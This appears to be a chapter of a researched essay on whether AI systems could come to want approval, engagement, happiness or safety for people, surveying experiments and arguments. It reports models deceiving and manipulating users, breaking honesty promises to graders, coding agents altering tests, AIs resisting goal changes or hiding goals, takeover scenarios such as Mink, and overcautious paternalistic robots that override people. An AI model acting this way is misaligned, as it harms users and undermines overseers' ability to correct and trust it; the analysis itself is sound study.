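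The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them often helped, but in the booking task it also changed the form of the harm. The model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

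Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, including when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples could improve the scores while leaving the harmful behavior in the therapy setting largely intact.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setup with undecided users is unrealistic. But the argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers and that a model can recognize them.

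### Winning approval and wanting it

All these studies support the claim that training on people's judgments can produce behavior that wins approval. Researchers have observed this behavior, but they can only infer that the resulting system has approval as its *goal*.

The inference is risky because a habit can look like a goal. A model that has learned to repeat whatever opinion a user expresses will please most people. But it will keep agreeing even with a user who dislikes being agreed with all the time, whereas a model whose goal is approval will start to disagree.

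Some sycophancy does not come from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of small models from the base version onwards. Every base model already gave way to claims in a question, and gave way more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because a user objects was largely absent in base models but appeared in every version with later training. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy whose outputs looked much alike. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal states separated them perfectly. Sycophancy may therefore come from several mechanisms rather than one desire to be liked.

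Sycophancy is also easy to reduce. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%, although most of the models became colder towards users. This looks more like a default way of responding than a fixed goal, though a model that wanted to please whoever wrote its instructions would have changed in the same way.

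Asking a model about its motives does not establish what they are. When Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative model a private scratchpad to reason in, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but this reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice.

A better test is to change what the model believes will win approval and see whether its behavior changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a task it could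 complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

In a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version therefore followed its beliefs about the grader much more closely than the earlier one, even against its developers' wishes. To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

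A habit is also unlikely to produce new ways of winning approval. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), two teams at Anthropic taught a model about various errors that reward models make and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that its training had never rewarded. The teams gave the model this objective deliberately, so the result shows what such a goal looks like, but not that ordinary training creates one.

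Even a model that passes both tests might want approval only as a means, for instance to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. To do that, researchers would need cases where approval leads to nothing else, like the useless key in the grid experiment. A model might learn that a user's opinion will never reach its developers and cannot affect what happens to it. If it still deceived her to win her praise, and did so across many settings, that would be much better evidence that approval is a final goal.

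It would also matter whether the model wanted the person to be pleased or only wanted a high score. The grader in the o3 experiment was a program, so those results give little evidence about any wish to please people. To test for one, researchers could ask a model to choose between pleasing a user whose rating nobody records and getting a top rating for an answer nobody reads. A model that consistently chose the rating would fail the absence test, because it could get what it wanted in a world without people.

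## Seeking attention and continued use

Every night, many people open an app they wish they used less, and they might give it two stars if asked to rate it. An AI that wanted their time would be doing very well with these people, even though one that wanted high ratings would have failed.

*Engagement* is how people behave with a product, including how long they spend on it, how often they click, whether they come back (which companies call *retention*) and whether they keep paying. Approval is a judgment they state, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. The two usually go together, because people tend to return to things they like. But people sometimes keep using a product they don't like, whether out of habit, boredom or loneliness, or because all their friends are on it.

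An AI whose goal was engagement would need users, so its goal would be about people, or about whatever it counted as users. But it would not need those users to be glad they had used it. If a woman told it that she wanted to spend less time talking to it, this would matter to the AI only as a sign that she might leave. It could respond by becoming more useful to her or by making her feel guilty about leaving, and whichever kept her more engaged would serve its goal better.

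### Changing people instead of serving them

Social media companies use recommender systems to choose which post or video a person sees next. Some of these systems learn by trial and error to get as many clicks or minutes of viewing as possible over time. A system can do this by finding out what a person likes and supplying it, or by changing the person so that they click more.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out mathematically. In the standard model of an AI that learns from rewards, a fixed rule, R, scores each action. In their model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. A recommender system typically gets its score from how the person responds at the time, so training maximizes

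R(action 1, θ₁) + R(action 2, θ₂) + R(action 3, θ₃) + …

Nothing in this sum requires θ to stay the same.

Suppose Nadia likes documentaries about birds, and an app can show her either those or clips of strangers arguing. These invented figures are the hours she watches:

| What the app shows | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Arguments | 20 | 50 | 70 |

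If the app shows Nadia arguments instead of the documentaries, she watches 10 fewer hours in the first month, because she doesn't much like arguments yet. But a month of them changes her taste, and in the second month she watches 20 more hours than she would have with the documentaries. If the app maximizes her total hours over both months, it will show her arguments from the start.

In general, if changing a person costs c in the first period and gains g in every later one, it pays over n periods when

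(n − 1) × g > c

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Here c and g are both 100, so his total score becomes positive at the third step. Before he saw the first one, Bob would not have wanted to see such content even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

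Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person yields a higher long-run average score than the unchanged one ever could, then every optimal plan over a long enough period includes changing the person. This holds even if the developers intend no manipulation, as long as they reward the total score and the system can discover what raises it.

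Making a system optimize only for the near future can prevent some harmful influence. If the app in the example counted only the first month, it would show Nadia her documentaries. But other harmful influence gets results immediately. Clickbait attracts more clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only for the near future will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

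Another remedy is to score everything by the tastes Nadia had when she installed the app. The arguments would count as 20 hours in both months, and the documentaries would score higher, 60 to 40. But this would also stop her from outgrowing her tastes. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, a system using his original standards would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest it would try to draw him back in. This applies the frozen standard to one person. Scoring everything by his *final* tastes is worse, because the system can then choose the tastes it is scored by.

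Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either could encourage influence that people would not want or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rule does not let the system act at all.

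Not all influence is bad. A tutor might make a bored pupil sit through some dull lessons until she comes to love chemistry. This follows the same pattern as the app that shows Nadia arguments, with a loss at first and a larger gain later. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story around an example, without changing the numbers, can make the influence look desirable. We therefore can't tell from the hours Nadia watches whether the app has benefited her.

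### Twitter, companion apps and loneliness

The best evidence that engagement and preference differ comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm with those users would have seen if tweets were shown newest first. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said this content made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

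This comparison supports the causal claim that the ranking exposed people to more hostile content than they would otherwise have seen. It does not show that the ranking changed anyone's tastes, as the app changed Nadia's. To test that, researchers would have to keep people on different rankings for some time and then see whether they had come to want different things.

Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but the ranking might also have reinforced views that users already held. Replacing engagement with approval could therefore bring back a milder form of the problem with flattering chatbots, since people like to hear that they are right.

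Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can try to keep a user from leaving when she says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a test of how apps such as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai respond to a goodbye. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play a human user. It opened with a question or a casual remark, chatted for a while and then said goodbye. Two people sorted the apps' replies into categories, and two of the authors judged whether each reply to a goodbye was manipulative.

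The researchers identified six kinds of manipulation. In one, the chatbot implied that the user was hurting it by leaving. In another, it pressed the user to stay and answer its questions. Using a simulated user let the researchers hold many similar conversations, but in this part of the study they could observe only what the apps do, not how people react. A lonely man whose companion said it would miss him might stay for another hour, or he might find the message creepy and delete the app.

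The effects of extended use on people are harder to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), part of a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a four-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned how people communicated with a chatbot and what they talked about, and measured their loneliness, their contact with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and whether their use had become a problem. Random assignment let them test whether the mode or topic of conversation caused any difference between the groups.

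Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* summarizes the project as finding that most people do not form an emotional relationship with a work-focused tool like ChatGPT. Among the minority who do, heavy use went along with loneliness, less contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. This result, which received the most attention, is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but lonely people may also have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and something else, such as losing a job, could cause both.

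According to the trial's write-up, high use alone cannot explain how people fare. It cites earlier work in which talking to chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term. Researchers could test the effect of heavy use by limiting chatbot time for a randomly chosen group and leaving everyone else's unlimited.

These studies therefore leave a gap in the case against engagement. A company can see that a user talks to its chatbot for five hours a day, but it cannot tell from this figure alone whether the chatbot is making her life worse or is the best part of a life that was already going badly.

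### The company's goal and the AI's

When an app tries to keep people talking, the goal is usually the company's. Platformer reported on Luke Whiting and Max Ockner, who used Anthropic's Claude to create characters that people could message on Instagram. Their math tutor, parenting expert, financial adviser and life coach attracted little interest, but a tarot reader called Iris Winter attracted a lot. After a certain number of free messages, the bot sent a payment link and asked for a few dollars to continue.

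As thousands of messages came in, the founders noticed that many users were in distress. Some were close to homelessness and others wrote about harming themselves. A small group talked to the bot incessantly. The founders decided to shut it down.

The interest in longer conversations came from the business model, specifically the payment link, and Claude could have told the same fortunes without it. The goal also ended when the two founders changed their minds. If the *AI* had wanted to keep its users talking, that would not have been enough to remove the goal.

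Even a chatbot that begs its user to stay may not have the goal of keeping them there. The company might have instructed it to plead. The chatbot might have learned to plead in training because longer conversations earned higher scores. Or it might be imitating clingy lovers in the novels and messages it learned from. The replies the researchers collected from companion apps would look much the same in all three cases.

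As with flattery, a habit and a goal would lead to different behavior in some cases, such as when users come back sooner if the chatbot lets them leave gracefully. A chatbot that aimed to retain these users and knew what worked would let them leave. So an AI that was pursuing engagement might look less needy than one that had only picked up a needy manner, and its users would have less to complain about.

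The companies do not want everything their chatbots do, either. In September 2025, Nate Soares discussed the death of Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports Soares's view that the makers had not wanted their AI to behave as it did, and that this should serve as a warning about more powerful systems. The case is some evidence that developers do not fully control what they train, but not that ChatGPT wanted Raine's attention, because a system can do something its makers never intended without having a goal that explains it.

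### Mink

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what would happen if the AI itself had the goal. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users and keep them coming back. They first suppose that training works perfectly and Mink wants exactly what its makers rewarded, a case they call a fairytale. According to *A review of Nina Panickssery's review of Scott Alexander's*, a LessWrong post about an early dispute over the book, they argue that things go badly for humanity even in this simple case, and that a more complicated one would be no safer.

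The fairytale goes wrong because Mink needs to be good company only while it is weak. If it became powerful enough to arrange people's lives, it would have much better ways to keep them talking. A woman with a job, two children and a normal need for sleep can spare Mink perhaps an hour a day. For Mink, she would be a better user without the job and the children, and better still if she could not leave the room or if a drug kept her delighted. The makers never rewarded Mink for leaving people free, because their customers were already free.

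Yudkowsky and Soares then complicate the example, arguing that training is unlikely to give an AI exactly the goal its makers rewarded. Mink might come to want delighted conversation, no matter who it is with. Existing people would then have to compete with any conversation partner Mink could design. Scott Alexander writes in his review of the book, part of which appears in Scene Wiki's *mink*, that Mink may really want "perfect optimized partners" and will lie about it. These partners would be stand-ins for people, like the approving creatures of *AI 2027*, and Mink would have little reason to keep the woman with the job and the children.

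Suppose instead that Mink wanted some feature of delighted conversation, such as certain phrases that happy users typed during training. A program that printed those phrases all day would then satisfy it. This goal fails the absence test, because Mink could achieve it on an empty planet. So complications can change Mink's ideal world from one with captive people to one with artificial people, and then to one with nothing like a person in it, which means that an engagement goal that is wrong enough is no longer about people.

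Affection for people could go wrong in the same way. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI whose makers encouraged it to love its creators. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people came to care mostly about things that used to go along with having descendants. An AI's love for its creators would probably resemble human love just as loosely. With even one simple complication, they write, the AI might preserve people as if in amber or keep them alive against their will. It might also stop them from having children, make the last generation fairly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. They say they can't predict the actual outcome but expect it to be stranger than any of these.

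Nina Panickssery, who is skeptical of the book's argument, criticizes the story about Mink in a reply to the LessWrong post. She accepts that the story is meant to be simple, but objects that it implies AIs will come to behave like perfect game-theoretic agents, ruthlessly pursuing one strange goal. She does not rule this out, but thinks experience with modern machine learning makes it far from inevitable. The LessWrong post had already reported the book's main answer to such doubts, which is that there are good incentives to train AIs to be this coherent and goal-directed.

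Much of the danger from Mink depends on this disagreement. An AI designed to prolong conversations, but also to be honest and follow instructions, might only press users a little to keep talking. Mink is dangerous because it has no other goals to weigh against engagement and is powerful enough to achieve the one it has.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raises the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. They argue that a navigation system able to cross any city must in some sense want to reach its destination. The review replies that such a system finds a way around a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. If having a goal means steering towards an outcome, the chess program does have one, but pursues that goal only within the game. The navigation example gives no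 reason to think that a chatbot steering each conversation towards another message would also try to stop its makers from retraining it, or would do anything to people who were not talking to it.

In a note added when the review was republished, the reviewer reports moving slightly towards the book's view because of an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. When researchers told the models that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of the grades were positive. When they said a positive grade would lead to the punishment, only 3% of the grades for the same transcripts were positive. The reviewer concludes that the models were guided by what they expected to happen, and calls this a gesture towards a goal but not yet a goal.

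Researchers could use a similar design to look for a goal like Mink's. In otherwise identical conversations, they could tell a companion chatbot either that a warm goodbye makes a user more likely to return or that it makes her less likely to. If the chatbot's goodbyes were colder in the second case, even though the company had not told it to retain users and no reward depended on retention, it would be steering towards her return.

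## Maximizing measured happiness

An AI might want people to be happy, which sounds much safer than wanting their approval or attention because the goal is meant to benefit them. To pursue it, the AI would need a way to measure their happiness. Since the early 2000s, researchers have argued about what a very capable AI would do if its goal were to maximize that measurement.

### Training machines on smiles

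The argument began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that feel "unconditional love for all humans." He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

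Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their basic values, "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value whatever raised the predictions.

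Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If three people have happiness scores of 4, 8 and 9, the average is 7, and killing the unhappiest person raises it to 8.5. His model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the plan would be fatal. In a May 2003 mailing-list exchange, he wrote that a drug could satisfy such a machine's goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) answered that any intelligent mind would learn to connect human happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to give her drugs or replace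 her with a doll and a tape recording.

Presumably, though, Hibbard also wanted his wife to be well. A machine that valued only the sound would learn that family and freedom tend to produce it, and would support them until it found a more reliable source.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligent machine would recognize happiness better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He added that in his newer design, the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness based on whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that nobody hands an AI its code to look over and give back if the code does the wrong thing, because the "AI *is* the code."

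Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* (2008) contains two separate objections. The first is that a machine may learn the wrong idea of a smile. He tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photos perfectly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, an AI that learned about smiles from pictures of people, cats and boats would never have seen a molecular smiley face, and the training labels would not settle whether it counted as a smile.

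The other objection applies even if the machine recognizes smiles perfectly. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing." He thinks Hibbard's newer design would fail in the same way, by mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" A commenter on the essay added that the smiles an AI could earn early on would be trivial compared with those it could manufacture later, so its main reason for behaving well at first would be to deceive its programmers.

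Better training data could help with the first objection but not the second, because a machine that recognizes every smile correctly would still have smiles as its goal rather than the happiness Hibbard wanted for people.

### Smiles, feelings and lives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who tries to give an AI the goal of happiness directly. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," he writes, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it as enjoyment, or as the fulfillment of human nature, only replaces one undefined word with others. The definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses.

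Bostrom calls one result of getting this wrong *perverse instantiation*, which the EA Forum's entry *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goal in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. The AI need not be acting out of spite, despite the name, because it does exactly what its goal requires and ignores everything else the programmers cared about.

John Danaher summarizes Bostrom's examples for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In the first, an AI has the goal of making us smile, so it paralyzes our faces. The programmers change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They change it to "make us happy", and the AI puts electrodes in our pleasure centers and leaves them on.

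A smile or a high score on a questionnaire is only a sign of happiness, and a paralyzed face can smile while its owner is terrified. The last attempt fails differently, because the electrodes produce the feeling itself, or at least one kind of it. Someone with electrodes in her brain may feel wonderful for fifty years, but that doesn't settle whether her life went well. The same question arises for Darwall's deluded novelist.

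These goals call for different remedies. A better instrument, such as a scanner that detects real pleasure, would stop an AI from mistaking paralyzed faces for happy ones. But it would not help with the electrodes, because they produce real pleasure, which the scanner would correctly detect.

The goals also differ in how much they depend on people. If mannequins count as smiling, the goal of having more smiles can be met without people, so it fails the absence test. An AI whose goal is the feeling of happiness needs someone to feel it.

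### The experience machine

Suppose an AI did maximize the feeling, with no measurement errors. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that does something very similar. You float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain so that you feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know that they aren't real. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

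Nozick thought we would not choose to live in the tank, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. We want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. If Nozick is right, an AI that put everyone in a tank would give people one real good at the expense of the others.

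*Hedonists* hold that how good a life is for someone depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant it is. They can reply that our reluctance is poor evidence. People may worry that the machine will break down, even though the story rules this out, or may prefer the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. Nearly half chose to stay, and half did when he added that in reality they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have left.

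Hedonists can also explain why we care about truth and friendship. As with the love of money that Mill described, we first want them because they usually make us happier, and then keep wanting them even in an imaginary case where they would not. On this account, wanting them in that case would not make them good for us.

De Brigard's result weakens Nozick's argument but does not establish hedonism, since the other half of the students chose to leave. Even if hedonism is true, it doesn't justify everything the AI would do. A hedonist can agree that a woman would be better off in the tank and still think it wrong to put her there after she has considered the offer and refused. Hedonism about what is good for a person also doesn't imply that people are replaceable. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a passage in which Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagine a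 genie that maximizes pleasure by filling the universe with trillions of digital minds, each repeating a single pleasant experience. Those minds would be stand-ins that replace the woman in the tank.

### Two goods and one budget

Most people think pleasure is one good among several. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled an AI whose goal covers only some of the things a person values. The world has L attributes, and the person's *utility* (a number for how good the world is by her standards) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI's goal depends on J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the AI keeps changing the world until it has achieved this goal as fully as possible.

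The AI measures its J attributes accurately, so the model fits an AI that pursues real pleasure better than one that counts smiles.

Suppose an AI runs a care home with 100 hours of staff time a day. It can spend them on entertainment, e, or nursing, n, and the residents' lives go as well as

√e + √n

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either helps less than the one before. The AI's goal is the residents' enjoyment, which in this example depends only on e, and nobody measures nursing.

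| Entertainment (hours) | Nursing (hours) | How well lives go |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Enjoyment rises with every row. The residents' lives improve at first, because they had too little entertainment, but then decline until they are worse than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Whichever two the system optimized, total utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

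They proved that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out ends up at the lowest possible value. The proof is that if the care home still had one hour of nursing, the AI could get a higher score by turning that hour into entertainment, so it would not have settled.

With a floor of zero, the damage in the care home is limited. But the AI might also be able to take away things the residents already have, for example by selling their medicines and wheelchairs to pay for more entertainers. Suppose we count this as negative hours of nursing, each of which makes lives worse by 1. At −50 hours of nursing, the AI can provide 150 hours of entertainment, and lives go as well as √150 − 50, or about −38. At −100 hours, the figure is about −86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, under a certain condition, however bad an outcome we name, the AI will end up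 with one at least as bad if the floor of some unmeasured attribute is low enough.

The condition is that for every level of utility, the set of possible worlds that reach it is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or worse than that level. Certain kinds of diminishing returns guarantee compactness. The care home meets the condition because entertainment adds less and less while selling wheelchairs keeps doing harm. If an hour of entertainment were always worth two of nursing, 2e + n would measure how well lives go, and it would keep rising as the AI sold the wheelchairs, from 110 at the start to 250 at −50 hours of nursing.

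The damage also stops if the AI has to leave everything outside its goal as it found it. But its designers would have to protect a very long list of things, most of which nobody has written down. Alternatively, the home's manager could check on the AI regularly and change its goal when nursing starts to matter more than entertainment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updates like this can guarantee improvement for a while if the AI wastes nothing and acts slowly enough for her to react. The AI must also let her make the change. An AI whose only goal is enjoyment has a reason not to, because the new goal would lead to less of it.

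A proxy can also fail by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a very good outcome by passing through a slightly unpleasant state that is useful only as a means. Reaching the outcome also commits the agent to a long period in which little happens. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the unpleasant state, the agent can get a higher average score by staying there forever instead of going on to the outcome its designers wanted.

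A weaker AI might only help the care home. If it could move only 40 hours from nursing to entertainment, it would stop at the best row in the table. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a related result, Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Even when designers convey very little about what they want, some goal will improve on the AI's uninformed behavior, as long as constraints keep the AI close enough to that behavior. While an untrained robot only falls over and lies there, a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

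Marklund and colleagues also estimated how much information a designer would have to give a very capable AI to make a fixed goal about outcomes safe. The amount grows roughly with the information needed to identify one safe outcome times the number of alternatives the AI needs in case that outcome is impossible. For an AI that writes and operates a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives. But their theorems assume that the AI can't infer anything about other kinds of outcomes from learning how good one outcome is. People do make such inferences. For example, someone who knows that it is bad to sell a resident's wheelchair can work out that it is bad to sell her hearing aid.

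### Knowing what people meant

Richard Loosemore thinks these stories about happiness contradict themselves. The title of his paper comes from a magazine article by Gary Marcus, who wrote that a computer with the goal of maximizing pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Muehlhauser imagined an AI that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore writes that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

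Loosemore also argues more generally that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to stop searching before it finds the best answer. The dopamine drip story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error. Loosemore thinks no intelligent system could combine that reply with knowledge of its own fallibility. In his view, it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account. He adds that no human-level AI of the rigid, logical kind in these stories had ever existed, whereas there were about seven billion intelligences of the more flexible kind, namely people.

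Loosemore is right that a fallible machine should listen to some complaints. If the programmers say that the drip will stop working after a month, they may know something the machine has missed. But if they say that they never wanted a drip, the machine can agree. It has learned a fact about the programmers, but its goal is pleasure, not what they had in mind. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his reply similarly: the AI knows what we meant, but its goal is to make us smile. The lawyer Hibbard worried about is in the same position, since lawyers who look for loopholes often understand a law's purpose well, and this helps them get around it.

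Current systems show some evidence of this. Marklund and colleagues mention reports that coding agents have changed the tests for their own software to score better. These agents can usually explain what a test is for, so they probably don't do this out of ignorance.

Loosemore also suggests a remedy: include a part that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy the programmers might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would do that *before* checking with them, if its instructions are to check first. This is a good reply if the AI treats checking as a requirement. But intelligence alone would not make such an AI safe, because someone would have to manage to build in that requirement.

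A commenter on Loosemore's LessWrong version of the paper objected that the smiley faces and dopamine drips are only illustrations. The commenter argued that people can guard against any particular disaster once they have thought of it, but can't expect to think of them all.

### What language models change

Language models learned the word "happiness" from how people use it, and a chatbot can explain why a paralyzed face is not a happy one. Bostrom's statement that a programmer would have to define happiness in code is therefore no longer a reasonable description of the problem, though it was when he wrote it. Hibbard had expected something like this change in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), where he argued that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and that machines much more intelligent than people should be able to learn it too.

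This makes an AI much less likely to produce the molecular smiley faces through a simple mistake. Current models also understand a good deal of what their developers mean while the developers can still retrain them, whereas the AI in the older stories understood this only after it had become too powerful to correct. Developers can therefore describe a good life in ordinary words and use a model to judge whether another AI's plans would lead to one.

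Understanding the concept does not ensure good judgments, though. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues found to favor sycophantic answers are themselves language models. A model's verdict is also another sign of happiness, like a smile, and a capable AI might find plans that the model rates highly but that aren't good for anyone.

Ordinary concepts also don't settle unfamiliar cases. *Magical Categories* uses the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. An AI that had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks could not have worked out whether ending her life support was murder, because no ancient Greek had been in her condition. An AI that could redesign human brains would create many such cases. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing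 about the experience machine, but the writers disagree about it.

The bigger change may be in what developers are trying to build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that even small flaws in an AI's values would be a problem in the kind of system these arguments describe. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that the motives that matter most are those that make it reject going rogue. This leaves more room for error. An AI that refused to sell anyone's wheelchair, however much enjoyment the money would buy, could run the care home without the right theory of happiness. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually train a model for a limited time and then fix its parameters, so a deployed model is not explicitly maximizing any outcome, though it might behave as if it were.

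## Keeping people safe against their will

Safety seems a more modest goal than happiness. Nearly everyone wants it, and an AI could count deaths and broken bones without deciding what makes a life good. In "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), Jack Williamson imagined where such a goal might lead.

Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town, and their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". When a salesman named Underhill runs a red light, one tells him that "driving is really much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. He tells another that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, and it answers that this is impossible under their Prime Directive. By the end, the humanoids supervise everything people do and forbid whatever might hurt them. They make people who resist happy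 by operating on their brains.

The story leaves out the usual reasons for a machine takeover. The humanoids don't hate people or want to use their atoms for something else, and they are right that driving is dangerous. They also promise to obey, but only when obedience doesn't conflict with safety, so they will follow very few orders. An AI whose only goal is to minimize injuries will forbid swimming in a calm lake as well as Russian roulette, provided the ban itself injures nobody. It gives no weight to the pleasure of the swim, so even a one-in-a-million risk of injury is enough to justify the ban. Adding happiness to the goal might not help, because the humanoids' surgery also makes people happy.

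### Two mistakes a guardian can make

Philosophers call this kind of protection *paternalism*. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent, and only because she believes it will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own good is an example.

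By this definition, an AI that locks Ben in his home is paternalistic if it does so because it cares about him, but not if it merely wants him to be indoors. Ben might not notice the difference, but in the second case the AI isn't acting for his good.

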